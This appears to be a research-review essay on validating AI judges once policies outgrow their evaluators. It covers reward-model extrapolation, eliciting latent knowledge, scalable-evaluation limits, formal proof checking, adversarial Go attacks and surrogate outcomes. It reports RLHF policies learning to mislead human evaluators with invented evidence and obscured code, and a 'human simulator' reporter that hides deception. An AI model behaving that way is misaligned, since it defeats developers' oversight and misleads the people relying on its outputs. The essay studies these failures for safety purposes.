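Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's error on test data is low enough, the policy trained on it will be close to the best possible. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic kinds of data on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a very bad policy. The penalties commonly used in RLHF to keep a policy near its starting point do not remove the problem.

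A judge can do well in validation on an old policy and fail on a new one if the new policy often makes an error that the old one rarely made. Suppose the old policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 responses and the judge gives it full marks. A validation sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer, and one or two would barely change the judge's measured accuracy. If the new policy writes the same kind of answer half the time, the judge will approve a policy that is wrong at least half the time. The old sample would not have warned the developer, and collecting a larger one from the old policy would have been a slow way to find the problem.

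### Checking the judge on the new policy

If trusted labels are available, a developer can use the procedure in Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) to test whether the old relationship between judge scores and quality still holds. The developer first labels a small sample of the old policy's responses and fits a curve that converts the judge's score, and optionally the response's length, into predicted quality. The judge then scores the new policy's responses, and the curve predicts their average quality. Finally, the developer labels about 50 to 200 of the new responses and calculates the average difference between the labels and the predictions. If this average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the old curve does not apply, and the developer should refit it or stop using it to estimate quality.

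They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The old policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the judge was a small version of GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. The old curve passed for a model with 405 billion parameters and for the original model with a different system prompt. It failed for a policy instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the judge still correctly ranked that policy last.

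The success with the larger model is notable because the two models wrote very different responses. Landesberg and Narayan estimated how much information the old responses would carry if reweighted to stand in for the new ones. For the larger model, the estimate was 0.7% of the original sample. This share equals 1 ÷ (1 + χ²), so χ² is about 140. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues would guarantee an improvement only if the judge's score had risen by more than 7 standard deviations. The estimate is crude, since the same method gave 26% instead of 100% when they compared the old policy with a copy of itself. But the old curve clearly worked far outside the range where theory guarantees that it will.

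Another measure is the share of old responses that would be typical of the new policy. It was 19% for the larger model, which passed, and 26% for the unhelpful one, which failed. Low overlap therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show whether the judge will fail. The larger model was a modest test of extrapolation, because the ordinary policies had similar quality, roughly 0.75. Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, the test also could not reveal mistakes that GPT-5 and the judge share.

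A judge can also pass the check despite systematic errors. If its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, and the check would miss a bias of 0.04 about half the time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out too. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately, which is more useful for selection or training because both favour the top of the range.

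Even a check with plenty of labels may miss the change that matters. In the earlier best-of-2 example, 82% of the answers that the judge accepted from the weaker policy were correct. With the stronger policy, the judge accepted 80% of wrong answers instead of 20%, but fewer answers were wrong, so 82% of accepted answers were still correct. An audit of accepted answers alone would therefore find no change. An audit of all answers would show that 80% are correct, when the old figures predict 73%. A developer could take this as good news, because the policy is better than the judge's scores implied, even though recovery in best-of-2 has fallen from 70% to 10%. A developer who uses the judge to select responses has to repeat the selection test itself with the stronger policy.

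The old curve can also fail when the judge has not changed. If the judge still accepted only 20% of the stronger policy's wrong answers, 95% of accepted answers would be correct, because there would be fewer wrong ones to accept. In a separate test on pairs of responses, Landesberg and Narayan changed the balance of positive and negative labels in the sample used to fit the curve. When positives made up 30% or 70% of that sample, compared with about 51% of the test data, the curve's estimates were off by 0.14. A method based on the judge's error rates stayed within 0.007. But that method assumes that the error rates stay the same, and a stronger policy with subtler mistakes is likely to change them.

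### When extrapolation is reasonable

Without labels for the new policy, one reason a developer might still trust the old evidence is that the policy has changed only a little. If a judge has lost only a point or two with each of the last few policies, it probably won't collapse with the next one, provided the next step is of similar size. Developers can collect this record by running old judges on later models' answers once they can check those answers, much as Singh and colleagues did. The record is better evidence about the next policy than about one ten steps ahead, because small losses add up and may grow as the capability gap widens.

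What counts as a small step depends on the task. An agent's individual choices may barely change and still lead it to very different situations. If it makes 100 independent choices and χ² is 0.05 for each, χ² for the whole sequence is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. In a simulation of diabetes care by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the original eventually drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Developers should therefore compare the situations that two agent policies reach as well as their individual actions.

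Overlap between the two policies' outputs is a firmer reason to expect the evidence to carry over. Suppose the old policy solves a problem 20% of the time and the new one 90% of the time, with the same solutions and mistakes. Then χ² is only about 3, and the judge's error rates on those solutions and mistakes still apply. If the new policy instead solves the problem by a method the old one almost never used, χ² could be enormous even at the same success rate, and the old record would include almost no examples of the judge grading that method. Evidence from weaker policies is therefore much more useful for assessing the judge when a new policy is more reliable than when it has new abilities.

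Extrapolating further requires a known reason why the judge should work on outputs unlike any it has seen. There is one for a program that runs code against a complete set of tests, because its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the code. For a language model acting as a judge, the reason might be that it can solve the task itself and compare answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports results that fit this idea. Every judge tested was better at assessing other models' answers to questions it could answer correctly than to questions it couldn't. This could partly be because those questions are easier for any judge to assess.

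If a judge relies on its own ability to solve problems, it will be less reliable with a stronger policy, which will attempt problems the judge can't solve. A developer can check for this in the data already collected by separately measuring how accurately the judge evaluates answers to questions it gets wrong when it tries to solve them itself. If it does little better than chance on those, its accuracy on the rest is no reason to trust it with a policy that can solve problems it can't.

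## What can serve as the criterion once a policy surpasses its human evaluators?

Checking a judge on a new policy requires trusted labels or a trusted final result. People usually supply these, either by grading outputs or by writing an answer key in advance. If the policy is superhuman, human grades may no longer measure quality.

Human verdicts can sometimes still serve as the criterion, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work such as consultations and documentation. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version built for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Physicians wrote the test conversations and took part in the scoring, so they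 could apparently recognise better answers than their colleagues had written. Human verdicts fail as a criterion when evaluators can no longer tell the policy's good outputs from its bad ones, which may happen well after the policy overtakes them at the task.

### A truthful judge and a judge that imitates people

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and mechanical devices. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the best-rated prediction. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a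 fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, can earn the same rating as one that stops a thief.

To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out that the picture will be false. The researchers therefore consider adding a second part, a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

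Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's conclusions into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer instead. Their answers are identical wherever people are right, so the training data don't favor either reporter. They differ only when a plan fools the people watching, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

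Validating an AI judge against human verdicts has the same problem. Suppose people grade 1,000 outputs and are right about all of them. A truthful judge and one that imitates people both score 100%, and best-of-n selection brings the same gain with either. Grading another 10,000 outputs of the same kind would not distinguish them. If people are wrong about 50 of the 1,000 outputs, the imitator still scores 100%, while the truthful judge drops to 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favours the imitator.

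In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians grading responses to one set of medical cases agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the best AI judge agreed with them 82% of the time. If two equally accurate doctors give yes-or-no verdicts and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with each doctor about 87% of the time. A higher figure would suggest that the judge had learned the doctor's mistakes.

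The argument doesn't show that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think a direct translator might be the more natural result, since the predictor has already modeled the situation. But developers can't tell which one they have from a good record on cases that people understand. More cameras would help only until a plan was sophisticated enough to fool them all. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state but reveal none of the predictor's information about the situation.

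### Approval can rise without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce outputs that fool people. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare human approval with correctness. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to evaluate it, far too little to read the whole passage. In the other, a policy wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Both policies had 7 billion parameters, and evaluators did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

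The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering policy, each with a different reward model. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | reward model trained on human verdicts for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
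| Questions | reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. Evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Rewarding true correctness instead made the policy more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

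The programming experiment shows clearly how downstream validation can mislead. The judge's scores served as the reward and were meant to imitate the human evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests. The scores' correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. A developer would have been satisfied with that agreement, and also with the results of training on the scores, because human approval rose by 14.3 points. Only the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, showed that the policy had hardly improved.

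The trained policies misled people in recognisable ways. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

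The policies were small, and people without a time limit could have found the right answers. The experiment therefore imitates a capability gap by restricting the evaluators' time. A longer review would probably remove some of the effect, but more time may not help an evaluator who can't follow the policy's reasoning at all.

### What experts can still tell apart

In February 2026, First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics, attracted many AI-written solutions. Scientific American described most of them as "very convincing nonsense" and reported that experts would need days to check them properly. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that the company initially thought its attempt at the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others. Experts found the error, but too slowly to provide verdicts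 for a training run.

Someone who can see what is wrong with an output should usually be able to improve it. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revised abstracts of scientific papers, making an average of about 300 edits to each, but the final quality was no better. The AI-written abstracts had faults to correct, as they were less coherent overall than those written by people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the person was better at the task, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. This suggests that people could not reliably spot the AI's mistakes, since they would otherwise have corrected those and left the rest alone. However, most of the systems in these experiments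 are now old, and the results varied widely.

Experts sometimes can't provide a stable ranking even when superhuman ability isn't at issue. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured agreement on whether astronomy questions had been "substantially resolved", using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.17 between an expert and a non-expert. It was between 0.17 and 0.26 between the expert and each of five AI models, and newer models did no better than an older one. The paper attributes this partly to a vague definition of "resolved", so the low agreement isn't evidence that the models know more than the expert. But labels this unstable would be a poor basis for choosing between two judges.

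Experts may also stop giving independent verdicts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed computer science researchers a model's verdict, and sometimes its reasoning, when it differed from their own. The researchers adopted the model's verdict more often on topics near their field than on topics they knew deeply. This may well have made their labels more accurate, but it also makes the labels less useful for testing a similar model, because an argument that persuades the expert changes both the criterion and the judge's score.

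These studies show several ways human verdicts become less useful as AI work improves, especially when the evaluator has little time or works outside their main field. None of them directly tests whether experts can rank outputs from a policy that surpasses them in their own speciality.

### How far a few true labels can stretch

A developer might still get a small number of trustworthy labels, perhaps from experts who spend days on each output. The obvious way to save money is to have an AI judge grade thousands of outputs and use the true labels to correct its bias:

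estimated accuracy = average judge verdict on the unlabelled outputs + average of (true label − judge verdict) on the labelled ones

This correction removes the judge's average bias but still needs true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the policy's outputs, no unbiased method can use the judge to cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many outputs the judge grades, provided the judge and the policy are each right at least half the time.

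The judge errs when it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, while the policy errs whenever its answer is wrong. Wrong answers that the judge accepts count as errors for both. So if the judge makes at least as many errors as the policy, it must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones, which means that at least half of its rejections are mistaken.

Suppose a policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 errors. In the best case the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, so its 100 errors are all correct answers that it rejects. The 800 answers it accepts are all correct. Among the 200 it rejects, half are correct, and the verdict gives no further information about them. The variance of the true labels, which determines how many of them a precise estimate needs, changes as follows:

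- Without the judge: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- With the judge: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

The ratio is 1.8, so 100 true labels with the judge's help are worth 180 without it. For other policies, the same calculation limits the ratio to twice the policy's accuracy, which approaches two as accuracy approaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues state the general limit in terms of the correlation ρ between verdicts and true labels. The ratio is at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), and ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the policy.

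Without correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. If the judge gets 80 of 100 two-choice questions right and its answers are used as the answer key, a policy loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. If two policies both answer those 80 questions correctly and have true scores of 85 and 95, the weaker policy scores 95 by this key and the stronger one scores 85.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of true labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit applies to estimating a policy's average quality from random samples, so a judge that saves few labels there could still help with selection or training. But no number of weaker verdicts can replace true labels, and the result applies to human crowd workers as well as AI judges.

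The limit is much looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the policy, 100 true labels could be as useful as up to 2,000 without the judge. So a developer should look for tasks where a machine or an evaluator of modest ability can reliably check excellent work.

### Proof checking

Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* recommends checking whether an output does what it is supposed to do (functional correctness) wherever that is possible. In chess, for example, it is easier to see who won a game than to judge how good a single move was.

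The strongest example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had produced it with the AI model Claude as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, the people who maintain and use Lean certified that it was correct. They relied on four checks:

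1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its final theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

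*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. All the checkers examined an exported copy that could not run code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

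At that point, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood the proof. Like a program that runs tests on code, the checker applies the same fixed rules whoever wrote the proof. People still had to confirm that the short statement at the end meant what they thought it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done so before the proof existed, and Alpöge could not adjust the wording to suit the argument. That safeguard is weaker when a policy invents both a theorem and the definitions it uses, because someone then has to read the definitions, and an error in them would produce a valid proof of the wrong thing.

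Formal proof can also help validate judges of ordinary mathematical writing. A developer could let a judge choose among written proofs, translate a sample of its choices into Lean, and count how many pass Lean's check. This would work even with a policy far better than any mathematician. The weak point is translation, because a proof that fails to translate may be wrong or may be correct but hard to formalise. Leaving such cases out could make the judge look better than it is.

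Correctness is also only part of what mathematicians want. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified, taught and used. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb the ideas behind them.

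Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that mathematics is valuable for the understanding it gives, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is thousands of pages long, and no one person can fully absorb it. Mathematicians could interpret AI-written proofs together, as they have with other difficult work.

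Even if Nguyen is right, that interpretation takes place after Lean has checked the proof. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it is a short one built on a new idea or a vast one from which nobody learns anything. Validating a judge with Lean therefore gives a developer good evidence that the judge selects true theorems, but no evidence that those theorems are illuminating. If the policy is meant to advance mathematics in the declaration's sense, the developer needs a further criterion, such as whether other mathematicians go on to use the ideas.

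### Winning games

The rules of a game decide the result, so no expert has to judge it. Win rates show that Go programs have long been stronger than any human player, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed a serious gap in that evidence. The study trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Yet the same opponent lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo mainly by getting the program to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise.

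*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tests three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. After some further training, however, that opponent won 92% of games. The second method alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier opponents, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it in 81% of games. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

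A win rate covers only the opponents a program has played, just as a judge's record covers only the kinds of output it has graded. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that learns by playing against itself may never encounter certain positions. The remedy is to include opponents trained to find weaknesses, though the Go results show that a program that withstands several of them may still lose to the next.

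Human judgement remains useful here too. People who could never beat KataGo in an ordinary game can see that its ring is in danger and easily learn to avoid the mistake. Amateurs may not be able to rank two brilliant moves, but developers can still ask them to look for obvious blunders.

### Checks that catch only some errors

Many tasks have neither a formal checker nor a winner. Developers can still look for errors without knowing the right answer, for example by comparing a policy's answers with each other. Suppose a policy gives a bridge a 70% chance of needing replacement within ten years and a 60% chance within twenty. The chance within twenty years can't be lower than the chance within ten, so at least one of the figures must be off by five percentage points or more. An evaluator can notice this without knowing anything about bridges. The same method works on judges, which should give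 the same score to two versions of an answer that differ only in irrelevant wording.

Consistency checks miss any error that the policy makes consistently. A policy that gives a bridge a 90% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 95% chance within twenty is consistent, even if the bridge is sound. In Go, turning the board by 90 degrees should not change a program's assessment of who is winning, but a program that misjudges rings of stones could make the same mistake in all four orientations and pass. The check also cannot separate a truthful reporter from a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, because a person's mistaken picture of events can be consistent too. Developers who train a policy on these checks may make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

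#### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* addresses tasks that need knowledge from several fields when each expert knows only one. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate a policy's accuracy from such statements without knowing any of the correct diagnoses.

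In a simple version, each case has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one wrong answer chosen at random. A correct policy never gives the answer that the expert ruled out. A wrong policy gives it with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). Therefore:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of cases in which the policy gives the ruled-out answer

If each label rules out one of five possible answers, and the policy gives the ruled-out answer in 10 of 200 cases (5%), its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%. This estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, which state the correct answer. Here, the developer needs about 4.75 times as many labels for the same precision. That may still be worthwhile if ordinary labels are extremely rare.

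The method detects a policy that often chooses answers a specialist can exclude. It depends heavily on the specialists being right, because the formula multiplies their mistakes. If they rule out the correct answer in 2% of the cases above, the estimate falls from 80% to about 74%. A policy that is right where specialists are wrong would therefore look worse than it is. The method also requires a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't directly apply to a research plan or an essay.

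#### Peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, uses peer prediction, a method from economics that rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Suppose a developer asks models A and B why a chemical reaction failed. A small model initially gives B's actual answer a probability of 0.4, then raises it to 0.7 after reading A's answer. One simple reward for A is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.56. An uninformative answer would barely change the prediction, so its reward would be close to zero. The small model only has to assess how one answer bears on the other, which doesn't require working out why the reaction failed.

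Peer prediction allowed Qiu and colleagues to supervise much larger models. They took an 8-billion-parameter policy that earlier training had made less truthful and retrained it with rewards from a 0.135-billion-parameter model. The policy regained most of the truthfulness it had lost. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the larger model was more than 100 times the size of the smaller.

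Peer prediction's main weakness is that models can share a mistake. If models A and B both learned a false explanation from the same textbooks, one answer predicts the other very well and earns a high reward. Such overlap is plausible, since two leading models from different companies gave identical labels in 67 of 90 cases in the astronomy experiment (kappa 0.60), though neither agreed closely with people. They may have shared a better understanding of the questions or the same misconception, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone. Peer prediction is therefore more useful against a single deceptive model than against errors common to a whole generation of models.

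### Which tasks keep a usable criterion

Developers can still validate a judge on superhuman work when a fixed procedure measures the result and covers nearly everything they want. Programs with a complete specification and formal proofs of agreed statements qualify. Many engineering tasks also qualify, such as scheduling a data centre's work to use less energy, if the measurement includes side effects like delays. Games and other contests qualify too, but only for claims about the kinds of opponent tested.

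In medical diagnosis, specialists can still provide a weaker criterion if they can reliably rule out wrong answers. Forecasts and business plans can eventually be judged by their results, though these may arrive after training has ended.

Strategic advice, policy analysis and explanations of new theories currently have no adequate criterion once no available reader can assess their reasoning. Consistency checks and peer prediction can reveal some bad outputs, but an output that passes may still be wrong. Debate might let weaker judges evaluate more of this work, if the help it gives them is reliable.

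Much practical work combines parts that can be checked with parts that can't. A report on a new drug might contain calculations that a program can check and a recommendation that nobody can. If developers validate judges on the calculations alone, a judge that recognises good reasoning will score the same as one that only recognises correct calculations.

The most informative cases for telling a truthful judge from one that imitates people are those where people were wrong and something other than their opinion later showed the error. For example, reviewers may accept a proof that a formal check later shows to be faulty. If a judge has not seen the corrections and rejects many such proofs while still accepting sound ones, it is doing more than copying those reviewers. It could still be imitating better-informed people, and it would then fail on mistakes that they would also miss.

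## What use are results that arrive after training?

Outcomes that arrive after training, such as whether a forecast was accurate or how much profit a business plan made, could be used to validate an AI judge even when the policy is superhuman. But developers keep training new policies while they wait for the results.

### How old the evidence is

If an outcome takes L months to appear and a developer finishes a new policy every G months, the newest policy with full results is about L ÷ G generations old. When outcomes take 24 months and a new policy appears every 3 months, that policy is eight generations behind the current one. If development speeds up to one policy a month, the lag grows to 24 generations.

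The delay is usually longer than L, because someone also has to collect enough cases and analyse them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

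The trial's main criterion was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The people who read the mammograms could not have supplied this result because they did not find these cancers. Women joined between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022. Sweden invites most women to screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so follow-up had to continue into 2024. The findings appeared in January 2026, about 57 months after the first woman joined. A developer that produced a new policy every 3 months would go through 19 generations in that time.

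Figures on detection came much sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. In the final results, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

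AI support improved the early measurement much more than the late one. Based on the published rates, screening found nearly 80 more cancers with AI (about 340 against 260), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 against 93). Many of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, and chance could also explain part of the gap. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. Late outcomes are often rare as well as slow, so collecting enough of them takes even longer.

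Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, notes that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. A newer version already exists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on archived mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one, while the share of interval cancers went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update was better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find but not those they miss, a difference that could be seen only after the interval cancers had been diagnosed.

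### Predicting late results from early ones

A developer who can't wait needs a surrogate. The formal theory began in 1989 with the statistician Ross Prentice, whose work *Informed decision‐making* reviews. Prentice wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to serve as a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment must make no further difference:

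P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

With an AI judge, the policy is the treatment and the judge's score is the surrogate. The condition means that two outputs with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes, whichever policy wrote them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, or an unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

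One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. The method has three steps:

1. Take old data that contain both early measurements and final outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements.
2. Run a new experiment and record only the early measurements.
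3. Apply the formula to the treated and untreated groups. The difference between their average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. The comparison between the groups must be fair, as in a randomised experiment, and Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. The relation between early measurements and final outcomes must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

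These assumptions can hold well enough to be useful. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix experiments to predict effects at day 63. Across 1,098 test groups, the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the real results about 95% of the time. But they identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Overall agreement was probably so high because many changes had no clear effect at either date.

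Evaluators also need to convert the early data into a prediction of the late outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared several rules for deciding which customers a company should target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which makes this kind of prediction, were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a rule that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

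### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

Doctors once used irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for death from heart disease, because patients who had them were more likely to die. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts how regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

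Invented figures for two groups of 1,000 patients show how it can happen:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a regular heartbeat | 500 | 800 |
| Survivors among them | 450 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 500 | 200 |
| Survivors among them | 350 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| All survivors | 800 | 760 |

The drug gives 300 more patients a regular heartbeat, and patients with a regular heartbeat survive more often whether or not they took the drug. A surrogate index fitted to the untreated patients would predict 0.9 × 800 + 0.7 × 200 = 860 survivors, a gain of 60. But the drug also lowers survival by 10 percentage points, both among patients with a regular heartbeat and among those without one. This causes 100 deaths, so 40 more patients die with the drug than without it.

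A stronger correlation between heartbeat and survival would not rule out the surrogate paradox, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out: better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must improve the surrogate, and the treatment must do no harm among patients with the same surrogate value. The drug in the example breaks only the last condition, which nobody can check directly without the late outcomes of treated patients.

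An AI judge could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a new policy writes business plans that are better organised than the old policy's but rely on more debt. The judge rewards good organisation, which helps a business, but doesn't account for the debt. High-scoring plans still succeed more often than low-scoring ones, and the average score rises. But more businesses fail, because a plan from the new policy is riskier than an old plan with the same score.

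Landesberg and Narayan, who adapted the surrogate index to AI judges, address this problem by labeling a small sample of the new policy's outputs. That works when an expert or a stronger model can provide the labels. If the label is whether a business survives for two years, the check takes two years.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) describe a surrogate that failed for an AI agent running the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. When they optimised a daily measure of how well the agent restocked individual items, the daily scores rose but 90-day profit fell. A daily score for a single item did not account for the delivery fees that orders incurred, the shared cash they used up or the produce they left to age.

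Prentice's condition concerns individual patients or outputs, but a developer usually has to decide whether a whole change is worth making. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that the condition can hold perfectly within every experiment even though a change's effect on the score gives no information about its effect on the outcome. The reverse is also possible. The developer therefore needs a record of how far each past change moved the score and the outcome. Across 183 changes in an archive of Upworthy website experiments, Schultzberg found only a weak link between the two effects. A rule designed to limit harmful launches would have required an A/B test for every one of those changes.

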